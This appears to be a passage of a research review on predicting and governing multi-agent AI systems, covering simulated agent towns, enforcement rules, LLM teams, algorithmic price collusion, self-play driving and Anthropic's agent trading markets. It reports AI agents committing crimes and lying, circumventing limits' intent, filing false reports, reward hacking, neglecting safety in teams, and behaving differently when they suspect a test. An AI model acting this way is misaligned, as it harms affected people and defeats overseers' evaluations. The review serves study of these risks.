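| Mixed | 5 | 30 | 127 | 600 | 3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 12 | 23 | 23 | 0 |
| Claude | 0 | 0 | 0 | 29 | 10 |

The first three days show which towns would be violent, but are less useful for predicting how violent they would be. The log covers 17 calendar dates. If the first week's average pace had continued to the end, there would have been about 605 flagged actions in the Gemini town and 308 in the mixed town. The actual totals were 1,018 and 600. The Claude town had nothing flagged in its first week, but had 29 lies or deliberate experiments with false claims by the end.

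Early violations did not predict survival. After three days, the Gemini town had far more violations than the GPT-5-mini town, yet all the Gemini agents lived and all the GPT-5-mini agents died. Energy levels might have been a better warning sign. A forecast based on the first week would have come too late for the Grok and GPT-5-mini towns, because all their agents were dead by then.

The mixed town shows how a trend can mislead. Its crimes rose steeply and then levelled off, which the paper interprets as a sign that the behaviour had run its course or that the agents had begun to restrain themselves. The blog post has a simpler explanation: seven of the ten agents had died. The blog post also warns that agent societies can change so suddenly that monitoring and intervention may be too slow, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's optimism about early warnings.

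The simulated social networks provide better evidence that early behaviour can last, because there were many more of them. Roytburg and Ippolito divided each run into quarters and found that gpt-oss-20b attracted extra comments in both the first and last quarters. For example, Magistral agents commented on gpt-oss-20b's posts 72% more than random mixing would predict in the first quarter and 50% more in the last. This supports forecasting which model will attract the most attention in a similar network. Akkil and colleagues identified the early signs of how whole towns would end only after they knew the outcomes. A proper test would record forecasts after the first few days of new runs and then compare them with the results.

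## Can designers control the outcome by setting the rules?

A spectator of Emergence World could have predicted from the GPT-5-mini agents' falling energy that they would die, but could not have saved them. By removing the arson tool, a designer could have ruled out fires and might still not have known whether the town would survive.

Designers can either offer incentives, which change the rewards R and work only if the agents respond to them, or use enforcement, which changes the transition rule P.

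### A fine in the prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose that both get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 point if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. With a fine of f for defecting, one player's points are:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | 0 |
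| **Defect** | 5 − f | 1 − f |

Without a fine, defecting earns more whatever the other player does, so a forecaster can confidently predict that both will defect, even though both would prefer 3 points to 1. If the fine f is above 2, then 5 − f is less than 3 and 1 − f is less than 0. Cooperating is now the dominant action because it earns more whatever the other player does. Players who care only about their points will both cooperate, and nobody will pay the fine.

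A fine of 1.5 is too small to ensure cooperation, and it makes the outcome harder to predict than no fine would. Defecting then earns 3.5 against a cooperator and −0.5 against a defector, so each player does best by doing the opposite of the other. The game has two equilibria in which one player defects and the other cooperates, and a third in which each player cooperates half the time.

The fine also has to be larger if the designer doesn't catch every defection. A player's expected penalty for defecting is the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught, so if the designer catches one defection in three, the fine must be above 6.

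### Paying learners to change equilibrium

Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium of the original game, so a designer who can only hand out rewards would have to give each cooperator more than 2 points every round, forever, to sustain it. Moving players to an outcome that is already an equilibrium takes much less reward.

Take the two robots that have settled on the noisy radio channel B when both would do better on A. Halve their rewards, so that each gets 1 if both use A, ½ if both use B, and 0 otherwise. Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023), in *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, pay a player a small bonus α for choosing the target action, plus 1 point if another player has not chosen it. With α = 0.1, a robot's total is:

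| | Other robot on A | Other robot on B |
|---|---|---|
| **Pick A** | 1 + 0.1 = 1.1 | 0 + 1.1 = 1.1 |
| **Pick B** | 0 | 0.5 |

A is now the better choice in both columns. Once both robots use it, the designer pays each of them only 0.1 per round.

The method works with any learning rule whose regret per round, counting the payments, vanishes in the long run. Each time a robot picks B, it earns at least α less than it would have by picking A. If its total regret over T rounds grows no faster than √T, as it does for many standard learning rules, it can pick B in at most a share of roughly 1/(α√T) of the rounds. A larger bonus moves the robots to A faster but costs more. The best compromise is to set α in proportion to T^(−1/4), so that both the average payment and the share of rounds off target shrink at that rate. With 10,000 times as many rounds, both are ten times smaller.

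The designer's total payments still grow, and Zhang and colleagues prove that no fixed budget would be enough. With a fixed budget, the designer can make B unattractive for only a limited number of rounds. In the remaining rounds, B is still the best reply to B, so robots that keep choosing B have almost no regret.

Steering is harder in games with several turns if the designer sees only the moves that players actually make. The designer may then have to offer a payment at a position that play rarely reaches, and that payment has to be large to have any effect. No fixed cap on payments per round works for every such game. If the cap can grow with the number of rounds, T, steering is possible, but the average payment shrinks slowly, as T^(−1/8).

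That method also requires the designer to know the players' rewards. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) removes this requirement. The designer pays an agent for its actions and keeps adjusting the payments to make the agent's total reward as low as possible, while the agent tries to raise it. Suppose the agent values action A at 0.3 more than action B. On average, the payments settle at 0.3 more for B than for A, which cancels the agent's preference, so the designer can read the preference from the payments. The designer would learn little by raising the payment for B until the agent switches, because a learner responds to its whole history of payments.

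*Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, November 2026) extends this to games with several turns in which the designer sees only what actually happened. The algorithm learns the rewards, computes the best equilibrium for the designer and steers the players towards it using payments and recommendations. The average payment again shrinks as T^(−1/8), where T is the number of rounds, so making it ten times smaller takes 100 million times as many rounds. Yorulmaz and Başar tested the method on a coordination game and on Kuhn poker, a simplified version of poker.

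The proof assumes that before each round the designer shows every player a label, and that the player keeps a separate learning record for each label. A program can easily keep separate records, but a language-model agent that reads its whole history may not. In a one-turn game, the number of rounds needed to learn the rewards also grows roughly in proportion to the number of possible joint actions, and in the worst case no method can do much better. Ten agents with 39 tools each have about 8 × 10¹⁵ joint actions.

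### Do language-model agents respond to incentives?

*Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (2024) found that language-model agents often had vanishing regret in simple repeated games where they saw what every action would have earned. The steering assumption is therefore plausible for them, at least when the rewards are explicit.

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested how well changes to the game get language models to cooperate. They told six models to maximise their own points in the prisoner's dilemma and three similar games. In the unchanged games, all the models except the older GPT-4o nearly always defected. The table gives the average payoff on a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates:

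| Change to the game | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| None | 0.07 |
| Players meet new partners and see their full record | 0.23 |
| Players meet new partners and see a shorter record | 0.32 |
| The same players meet repeatedly | 0.59 |
| Players can let a mediator choose for them | 0.70 |
| Players can sign contracts with payments | 0.80 |

The contracts work like the fine in the prisoner's dilemma, except that the players propose them, vote on them and pay each other.

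Incentives affected these models, but game theory didn't predict by how much. Tewolde and colleagues prove that each type of change can support full cooperation in equilibrium, but that universal defection also remains an equilibrium under all of them. The theory therefore allows both the best result and the worst.

### Making crime impossible

Hyland-Wood and colleagues tested incentives and enforcement in a more complicated environment. CoordX World, their version of the Emergence World town, had ten Grok agents and 39 tools, and each run lasted two or three simulated days. Four of the tools let agents punch, intimidate, steal and commit arson. In the "strict" setting, the code checked every action before it took effect and blocked those four.

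Their first study ran each setting three times. Without enforcement, the three runs had 33, 4 and 0 crimes under identical rules. The run with 33 crimes ended with seven agents alive, while the other two ended with two and three.

No crimes occurred in the three strict runs, although agents tried to commit them 87 times. One of these towns still collapsed, with only three agents left alive. The other agents had run out of energy, which a ban on crime could not prevent. Many agents in the study died with unspent credits because they kept working but stopped recharging.

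For the second study, the researchers changed the town's economy. Among other things, an agent that reached zero energy now recharged automatically if it had credits. All five strict runs then had zero crimes, and none collapsed. The automatic recharge is also an enforced rule, but it is meant to prevent starvation. Because the researchers changed several things at once, the effect of the recharge alone is unknown.

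The small number of runs weakens some of these results more than others. The code guarantees zero crimes as long as it works correctly and the agents can't attack it, so eight runs confirm what a reader of the code would expect. Survival, however, depends on what the agents do, and one collapse in three strict runs, against two in three without enforcement, is almost no evidence about whether banning crime helps a town survive.

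In some runs, the code allowed a limited number of each crime. No run went over its limits, but in one run, the agents used up their intimidation allowance and switched to punching.

### Punishing crime instead

The second study also tested two settings that allowed crime but punished it. Victims and witnesses could report crimes at the police station. If a report was proven, the criminal lost Influence, a score that set its pay for work. In one setting, the chance of proving a report matched police figures from New South Wales, such as 49% for intimidation. In the other, the code kept a signed record of every action, so any accurate report was certain to succeed.

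Anchor, the conflict mediator, committed 90% of all crimes in the study. The totals for five runs of each setting are:

| Setting | Crimes by Anchor | Crimes by the other nine agents | Reports | Proven reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 152 | 39 | 3 | 0 |
| Punishment, uncertain proof | 249 | 18 | 43 | 17 |
| Punishment, certain proof | 251 | 9 | 11 | 11 |
| Strict | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

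The other agents committed fewer crimes when crime was punishable, but Anchor committed more. Agents filed few reports, so this was a weak test of punishment. In a third study, agents could file reports from anywhere, and they reported about a third of crimes. Anchor received 54 of the 57 punishments, and the median time between a punishment and the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour. Anchor's profile included an instruction to create conflict, and in its reasoning Anchor treated being reported as more conflict.

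A calculation like the one for the fine suggests that the punishment was too weak. An agent gained 80 Influence from an act of intimidation and lost 210 if a report was proven. If victims report a third of crimes and every report succeeds, the average loss per crime is about 69, which is less than the gain. If each report has a 49% chance of being proven, the average loss is about 34. For the punishment to outweigh the gain, agents would have had to report at least 38% of crimes in the first case and 78% in the second.

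But the agents may not have been weighing gains and costs. When the researchers switched off the effects of Influence in some runs of the second study, crime fell in three of six comparisons and rose in the other three. A larger fine might therefore not have changed Anchor's behavior. Nobody tested whether changing its profile would have.

Punishment had side effects too. In the third study, criminals made 32 attacks on agents who had reported them. Agents can also misuse penalties. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026), badly behaved agents filed false reports to have their competitors removed.

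Each setting had only three or five runs, and all the agents used the same Grok model. Because Anchor accounted for most of the crime, the experiments mostly tested whether punishment deters one agent prompted to engage in conflict. The researchers also have a stake in the result, since two of them designed the protocol behind the signed record and all three designed the rule system that blocks actions. To limit this bias, they preregistered their hypotheses and reported every run.

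Enforcement also depends on who runs the code. In a fourth study, three organisations shared the town, and the one hosting it exempted its own agents from the check. Anchor, one of those agents, committed 71 crimes in five runs. When the other organisations also checked every action, the same exemption led to no crimes.

### Organising a team

Designers of language-model teams often divide up the work and decide who can talk to whom, rather than fining agents or blocking their actions. These choices change what information each agent has and which tasks it treats as its responsibility.

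*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Under the instructions, the program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 people, which would raise the average cost across all patients to at least $1,445. The budget allowed only 14 treatments, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

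With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs written by teams than for programs written by a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but 1 to 5 points for two less capable models. On another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. Neither a model's behaviour when working alone nor its gap on another task would have predicted how its team behaved.

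Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, and less likely to fix a problem they noticed outside their own part. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. The difference fell to 4 points after adjusting for whether anyone had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. However, a language model judged these behaviours after being told how each program had performed, which may have made the link between behaviour and performance look stronger than it was. The link was also weaker in the news task.

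Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. The most reliable fix was to have the manager write a document setting out the safety requirements and put one programmer in charge of the safety of the whole program, with permission to change any file. This brought teams up to the level of single agents on the sepsis task, but closed only part of the gap for Opus 4.6 on the news task.

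The agents in those teams shared a goal. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that each served a different person but had to share something. They compared these teams with a single coordinator serving everyone. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5, as a percentage of the best possible result for the first two rows and of urgent patients booked successfully for the third:

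| Shared resource | Team | Coordinator | What helped the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 30% | 64% | A leader told to rank jobs by value |
| Queue for adding code to a project | 81% | 92% | Telling the agents the order of priority |
| Clinic calendar | 71% | 84% | Detailed instructions on booking |

In the computing task, larger teams did worse partly because many agents never acted. In teams of four, 66% of Claude Sonnet 5 agents acted, but only 10% did in teams of sixteen.

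In a fourth setting, the agents placed a group food order or made a booking, and one person had a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did. The agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the request, but in a third to a half of cases it ordered before the message arrived. Letting only a leader place the order didn't help. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 attempts, 47% succeeded with a leader and 46% with no change.

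An enforced rule worked better. When the researchers blocked the checkout until the ordering agent had read all its messages, 73% of the reruns succeeded. The rule raised Sonnet 5's success rate from 30% to 62%.

Leaders helped with the computing budget but not with the food order, because different things had gone wrong. The designers had to find out how each team failed before they could choose a rule that helped.

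### The rule as written and the rule as intended

The designer wanted agents to respect each other's requests, but the checkout rule can only make sure that an agent has read a message, which is easier to check than whether the agent acts on it. Even when a request reached the ordering agent in time, teams honoured it only 56% to 68% of the time.

Hide-and-seek had the same problem, since seekers could ride on boxes without breaking any rule in the code. A designer can add a rule once someone notices an exploit, but the new rule also covers only what it describes. When the agents in CoordX World switched from intimidation to punching, they stayed within the written limits but defeated the limits' likely purpose.

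Speech is particularly hard to control by setting rules. CoordX World's strict setting blocked the intimidation tool, but the agents could still send one another messages. Hyland-Wood and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could post a hostile message, mislead someone or conspire against a third agent using only permitted actions, but they did not measure any of this. "Zero crimes" therefore means only that no agent successfully used any of four tools. The agents may still have threatened each other in messages.

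The code could check which agent called which tool and how often, but it could not judge what a message meant to its reader. "I know where you live" may be a threat or an offer of a lift home, depending on what the two agents have said before. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite an earlier argument that no filter for meaning can be complete, partly because someone can assemble a forbidden message from permitted pieces. A designer can have a language model judge the messages, but agents may then learn to exploit its errors, as they can in adversarial training.

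Written rules can also forbid too much. In a standard test, an agent completed 77% of tasks under a security system that restricts what it can do with untrusted data, compared with 84% for an agent with no protection. Hyland-Wood and colleagues did not measure how much their own rules hindered honest agents.

In economics, an incomplete contract is an agreement that doesn't cover every situation. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) describes a recent proof that under such contracts, no mechanism can fully close the gap between what self-interested agents do in equilibrium and what would be best for the group. Agents that also care about the group's welfare can close it. The researchers who wrote the proof created such agents by adding an instruction to the prompt, but that instruction is a stated rule and works only if the agents follow it.

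## Do predictions from a simulation hold outside it?

A designer who finds rules that work in a simulation usually wants the result to hold elsewhere, such as in a real market or on a public road. Transfer is the extent to which it does. Measuring transfer requires observing the same thing in both settings and working out what differed between them. In Markov game terms, the second setting may differ in its available actions, transition rule, rewards or agents' policies.

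A forecast can be partly right. Prices might rise as they did in a simulated market, but by a different amount or for a different reason.

### Two sellers in a simulated market

In 2020, Calvano and colleagues had two simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market. The programs couldn't communicate, yet they came to charge well above the competitive price. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, rebuilt this market to find out why. Each seller pays 1 for every unit it sells and chooses among 15 prices from 1.43 to 1.97. If seller i charges pᵢ and its rival charges pⱼ, seller i sells

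qᵢ = e^((2 − pᵢ)/0.25) / (e^((2 − pᵢ)/0.25) + e^((2 − pⱼ)/0.25) + 1)

and earns (pᵢ − 1) × qᵢ. The 1 in the denominator stands for customers who buy nothing. The formula gives these profits per round:

| Prices | Seller 1 earns | Seller 2 earns |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.473, the competitive price | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| Both charge 1.925, the monopoly price | 0.337 | 0.337 |
| Seller 1 cuts to 1.66, seller 2 stays at 1.925 | 0.412 | 0.200 |

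In a single round, each seller therefore earns more by undercutting the monopoly price. Over many rounds, however, high prices can be an equilibrium if undercutting starts a lasting price war. With a discount factor of 0.95, a seller's total discounted profit is then about 6.75 from keeping to the monopoly price and about 4.65 from undercutting it. High prices could also be an equilibrium for the Claude agents that Anthropic observed matching each other's prices.

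The sellers learn by Q-learning. Each remembers only the two prices from the last round, which makes 15 × 15 = 225 states, and keeps a table Q with an estimate of the long-run value of every price in every state. After charging price a in state s, it updates one entry:

new Q(s, a) = 0.85 × old Q(s, a) + 0.15 × (profit + 0.95 × the highest Q in the next state)

A seller usually charges the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tries a random one, and these experiments become rarer until they stop.

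Researchers measure the result with a collusion index, which is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained 1,024 pairs of sellers for 2 million rounds each. The index averaged 0.668, which corresponds to a price of about 1.775.

Calvano and colleagues thought that the sellers had learned to punish undercutting. When they forced one seller to cut its price for a single round, its rival cut its price too, and then both returned to the old level. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso saw the same pattern. The rival's price fell in 1,013 of the 1,024 pairs, and both sellers returned to their earlier pricing in 1,006. The explanation matters for transfer because a seller that had learned to punish undercutting could do so in any market.

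### The same sellers with a different rival

To test whether what the sellers had learned would carry over to a new rival, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso froze the trained sellers and paired each with a seller from a separate training run. The rules for prices, customers and profits stayed the same. The collusion index fell from 0.669 to 0.134, which corresponds to a price of about 1.53.

Calvano and colleagues had also paired sellers with new partners, but they let the sellers keep learning. The sellers' extra profit fell from 85% to about 20% of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit. It partly recovered only after tens of thousands of rounds at live prices.

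Further tests on the frozen sellers suggest that they had never learned to punish each other. When the researchers forced a seller to raise its price, which helps the rival, the rival cut its price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs. In 914 pairs, the two policies led back to the same pricing from all 225 states. These sellers would have returned to that pricing after any disturbance, so their return to it after a price cut is not evidence of a threat to punish.

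The high prices were also easy to exploit. In 92% of pairs, the one-round price cut from the original test was unprofitable. But Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the best possible policy against each frozen rival, which raised profits by 17.5% on average. In all but one pair, at least one seller could have gained by changing its policy, so these pairs weren't at a Nash equilibrium. Calvano and colleagues had reported that about half of their pairs were at an equilibrium along the usual path of play, and Lopes de Moraes and De Losso don't dispute that figure.

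*Learning to Charge More* (2025) gives a similar explanation, that the sellers in its model never learn how much they could gain by undercutting. It also proves a minimum probability that high prices will emerge, for any number of firms and any finite list of prices. This kind of model therefore does predict high prices, even if punishment doesn't sustain them.

Changing how the sellers learn can remove the effect. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, Asker and colleagues found that prices fell to the competitive level when short-sighted sellers also updated their estimates for prices they had not charged. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a review of the field, describes one study in which Q-learners that experimented often enough did not collude.

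Whether high prices last with new partners also depends on what the sellers remember. Eschenbaum and colleagues swapped frozen partners in a similar market with 20 prices, and found that prices fell to the competitive level on average. They attributed this to overfitting, meaning that each seller had learned habits that suited only its training partner. When they let each seller remember only its own last price, the high prices survived the swap. A forecaster would therefore need to know what the sellers remember, as well as the rules of the market, to predict whether the result transfers.

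Learning is also slow. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) notes that the simulated sellers in Calvano and colleagues' study needed about a million rounds, whereas real prices in one field study changed about once an hour. At that pace, a million rounds would take 114 years. But the paper shows that more advanced algorithms sometimes learn to collude much faster in the same kind of market. When they do, each seller's policy is a best reply to the other's. Q-learning's slowness is therefore little reason to expect newer software to price competitively.

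### German petrol stations

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017, which let researchers compare a real market with the simulated one. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) compared stations' margins before and after they adopted the software. A public body collects every station's prices, but nobody publishes which stations use the software, so the researchers had to infer which ones did.

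Clark and Ershov (2023) describe in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* how they identified stations that had adopted algorithmic pricing. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of four measures changed abruptly within four weeks: how often it changed its price, how quickly it reacted to rivals, how strongly it responded to oil prices, and how strongly it responded to local weather. About 20% of stations met this test, most of them in the summer of 2017.

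Stations that adopt the software may differ from the rest in other ways. For example, their managers may have already expected higher margins. To reduce this problem, the researchers used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted as a stand-in for encouragement from its head office, and estimated the effect from that encouragement instead of from each station's own choice. The estimate is valid only if the encouragement affects margins through the software alone.

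They found that adoption raised margins by about 15%, but only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted, and were then almost 40% higher than in markets where none had. An earlier working paper by Assad put the general effect at 9% and the effect in two-station markets at 28%, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

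In the simulation, the sellers' margin over cost was 0.775 with their training partners, 64% above the competitive margin of 0.473. With sellers they had not trained with, it was about 13% above the competitive margin. The petrol figure of almost 40% lies between the two, but it doesn't confirm the model's numbers, because Calvano and colleagues chose how sensitive their simulated customers were to price, and nobody knows whether the stations without software were charging competitive prices.

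The two markets were similar in that a few sellers repeatedly changed their prices and could see what their rivals charged. However, software firms disclose little about their algorithms, and the 2025 review finds little evidence that Q-learning is widespread. Commercial programs also start from historical data, and the sellers who use them have customers and costs that keep changing.

The simulation predicted the right direction, but possibly for a different reason. Where all stations had adopted the software, a station became more likely to cut its price immediately after a rival did, but no more likely to respond to a rival's price rise. The simulated sellers responded to both. Clark and Ershov consider the stations' response somewhat like punishment, though they know of no direct evidence of illegal conduct by any station brand or software firm.

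The partner-swapping test may also understate how well simulation results carry over to petrol stations. A station has the same neighbours for years and its software keeps learning, so neighbouring programs have time to adjust to each other. The test is more relevant to software that a firm trains in advance, freezes and then uses against unfamiliar competitors. The 2025 review mentions an experiment in which collusion broke down when the software moved from its training environment to a market.

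### Driving lessons without human drivers

In 2025, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues trained driving policies by self-play in a simulator called Gigaflow, without recordings of human driving. *SPACeR* (2025) credits them with showing that large-scale self-play can produce robust drivers. *TerraZero* (2026) reports that they randomized the training conditions so that the policies would cope with unfamiliar ones. But all the maps were synthetic, and all the vehicles handled the same way.

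The later paper *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) used the same ideas to prepare a driving policy for the streets of Tartu, Estonia. The researchers trained policies only on a map of that city, and these policies did worse than Gigaflow's on two outside benchmarks, CARLA and Waymax.

Some of the likely causes were faults in the rewards. The policies found ways to collect reward at traffic-light stop lines without driving as intended, and they ignored stop signs. Another cause was that the Tartu policies had come to rely too heavily on other cars cooperating. In self-play, every other car runs the same policy, so a car that pulls out too early usually meets one that brakes for it.

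Other skills carried over to scenarios that the researchers built to test them. The policies almost always turned from the correct lane and crossed intersections without collisions. As of August 2026, they had not driven in real traffic. The researchers named three remaining problems: the scale of training, the design of the rewards, and a real car's partial view of its surroundings.

Cars trained by self-play can also learn to drive safely with each other in ways that are dangerous around people. For example, they may all learn to keep left in a country where people keep right. *SPACeR* names divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads. To reduce it, the paper trains the cars with an extra reward for human-like behaviour, which comes from a large model of how people drive. The resulting policies performed about as well as leading policies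 trained to imitate human drivers.

It isn't clear that a driving policy needs to train with other learning cars. *DriveZero* (2026) compared a policy that trained as the only learner, among cars that followed recorded paths or a simple hand-written rule, with policies that trained among up to ten copies of themselves. The self-play policies averaged between 92.2 and 93.1 points over six tests. They did not consistently outperform the single learner, although they had received twice as many training updates.

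A real car also has to work from camera images, whereas a simulator can supply the exact position of everything. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), one policy learned to drive from this exact information, and a second learned to copy it using only simulated images. After a light adjustment to how it processed images, the second policy drove robustly on benchmarks with real-world observations. This is good evidence that the step from simulated to real images is manageable, but it doesn't show how other drivers would react to the car. In a test that replays recorded traffic, for example, the other vehicles keep to their recorded paths whatever the new car does.

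### Trading real belongings

For language-model agents, the closest comparison between simulated and real results comes from two markets among Anthropic staff. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude briefly interviewed each of 69 employees about what they wanted to sell and buy. Each employee then got a Claude agent with a $100 budget, and the agents bargained with one another on the employees' behalf over the company's messaging system. Nobody could step in once trading began.

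Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, with the same employees, belongings and interviews. Only one run was real, and the employees didn't know which until the end. In the real run, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then met to hand over the goods. They rated the deals at about 4 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides.

All agents in the real run used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's best model. In two of the other runs, each employee had an even chance of getting an agent that used the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The larger model did better on most measures:

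- Employees with Opus agents completed about two more deals than those with Haiku agents.
- For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, at a time when the median price was $12.
- An Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

The employees didn't seem to notice the difference, rating the fairness of Opus deals at 4.05 and of Haiku deals at 4.06. Of the 28 who had each model once in the two mixed runs, 17 preferred the results of their Opus run and 11 preferred those of their Haiku run. A split at least this uneven would have happened about a third of the time if they had chosen by coin toss. A designer who predicted satisfaction from prices would therefore have been wrong.

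Telling an agent to bargain hard had little effect. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. Once Anthropic adjusted for the higher asking prices, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) repeated the idea under tighter control. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. Their agents then traded the books to find each person one they would enjoy. The employees also ranked ten books so Anthropic could check how well each agent had captured their tastes.

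The agents put 61% of pairs of books in the same order as their owners did. Ten books make 45 pairs, so a typical agent got about 27 right, compared with 22 or 23 for guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation. Still, the market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about their owners' tastes, while the trading itself went well. Project Deal had a similar case, in which an agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had.

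Anthropic then reran every trading floor dozens of times with other models and instructions. The model again made more difference to the outcome than the instructions did, so the two projects agree on their main finding despite using different goods, offices and methods of comparison. But the traders in both were colleagues represented by models from one company. Anthropic points out that it didn't make the first market especially competitive, and that commercial traders might try to trick other people's agents into revealing information or making bad deals. Neither project tested how the agents would cope with this.

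### Predicting how people play new games

Simulated agents can also stand in for people, but an agent can match human behaviour in one game for reasons that don't apply to the next. Suppose that people with $20 to share offer a stranger between $6 and $9. An agent instructed to "offer a random amount between $6 and $9" reproduces this behaviour, but the instruction makes no sense when there is only $5 to share. Manning and Horton (2026) use this example in *General Social Agents* to explain why they tested their agents on games they had not used to build them.

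They began with a game in which two players each ask for an amount from 11 to 20 and receive it. A player who asks for exactly one less than the other also gets a bonus. Asking for 20 always earns 20. If the bonus is 20, asking for 19 earns 19 plus 20 times the probability that the other player asks for 20. These payoffs must be equal in a symmetric equilibrium, so that probability is 1/20. The same reasoning gives probabilities of 2/20 for 19, 3/20 for 18, 4/20 for 17 and 5/20 for 16, which leaves 5/20 for 15.

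Real players may not think this far ahead. A player who expects the other to ask for 20 will ask for 19, and one who expects 19 will ask for 18. Manning and Horton wrote prompts that told GPT-4o to reason to different depths, then chose the mixture of prompts that best matched data from fewer than 200 human players. They also tried prompts with no theory behind them, based on historical figures or Myers-Briggs personality types. Some of these matched how people played in one version of the game but not in others.

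In four new games with smaller ranges of numbers, the mixture predicted people's choices with 53% to 73% less error than GPT-4o without special instructions. Manning and Horton then defined 883,320 more games by varying the available numbers, the bonus and the way players earned money. Some rewarded cooperation and others were zero-sum. The researchers drew 1,500 of these games at random and had 4,500 people play one each.

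In the average game, the mixture gave people's actual choices 1.54 times as much probability as plain GPT-4o did, 1.38 times as much as a Nash equilibrium did, and 1.48 times as much as an established theory of players who reason to different depths did.

This is a real but modest improvement over deriving behaviour from the rules. If the equilibrium probability of a choice were 20%, a prediction 1.38 times as high would be about 28%. Manning and Horton can generalise to all 883,320 games because each had the same chance of being selected, but the random draw doesn't justify generalising to games outside that set. The result also covers only people's first attempt at a game, before they have learned from anyone else's play.

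### If an agent recognises a test

Unlike a Q-learner with a memory of two prices, a language-model agent reads a description of its situation, which may reveal that its actions have no real consequences. If the agent behaves differently when it suspects a test, the forecast will be biased even if the simulation reproduces every rule of the real setting. This can happen even if the agent's policy stays the same, because the clues are part of the state it observes.

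Suppose an agent breaks a stated rule in 10% of cases it believes are real and 1% of cases it believes are tests. If it recognises 80% of tests, a tester will see a violation rate of 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%. If it mistakes 5% of real cases for tests, its violation rate in real use will be 0.05 × 1% + 0.95 × 10% ≈ 9.6%. Repeating the test 10,000 times would make the 2.8% estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 9.6%.

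The bias could also go the other way. An agent that treats a simulated town as fiction might burn down a library it would leave alone if it thought the library was real. Testers therefore can't correct for an agent recognising the simulation by always assuming that real behaviour will be worse.

Project Deal contains a small example of an agent misjudging its situation. While arranging for one employee to spend a day with another's dog, the agent said it had been busy moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects that the model was playing the part of a person chatting online. To find out whether such misjudgements affect a forecast, a designer could run the same task with and without clues about the situation and compare the results.

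### When transfer was good

The cases differ in which parts of the setting stayed the same:

| Comparison | Actions | Other agents | Rewards | Did the result hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated sellers with new partners | same | changed | same | mostly not |
| Simulated sellers and petrol stations | similar | changed | similar | in direction |
| Tartu driving policies on outside benchmarks | similar | changed | changed | in part |
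| Project Deal and Project Swap | similar | similar | similar | yes, for the effect of the model |
| Agents fitted to one game and people in new games | changed | changed | changed | better than theory, with much uncertainty |

The experiment that gave sellers new partners is the cleanest, because only the partners changed. The result didn't hold, even though the actions and rewards were identical. A simulation's fixed rules are therefore a weak reason to trust a forecast if the agents will meet others they didn't train with. In Anthropic's two markets, the other agents stayed similar and the main finding held, although the goods were different.

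Similar rewards help only if they capture what the designer wants. The Tartu policies did what they were rewarded for, and the trouble at the stop lines arose because that differed from good driving.

Variation seems to help when the setting has to change. Manning and Horton discarded prompts that worked in only one version of a game, and the prompts they kept predicted people's choices in games with different actions and rewards. Gigaflow's varied training may also explain part of its lead over policies trained in a single city, though the Tartu researchers also attributed the gap to the smaller scale of their own training. But variation covers only what the designer thinks to vary. Gigaflow's cars all handled alike, so they never trained among vehicles that brake or turn differently.

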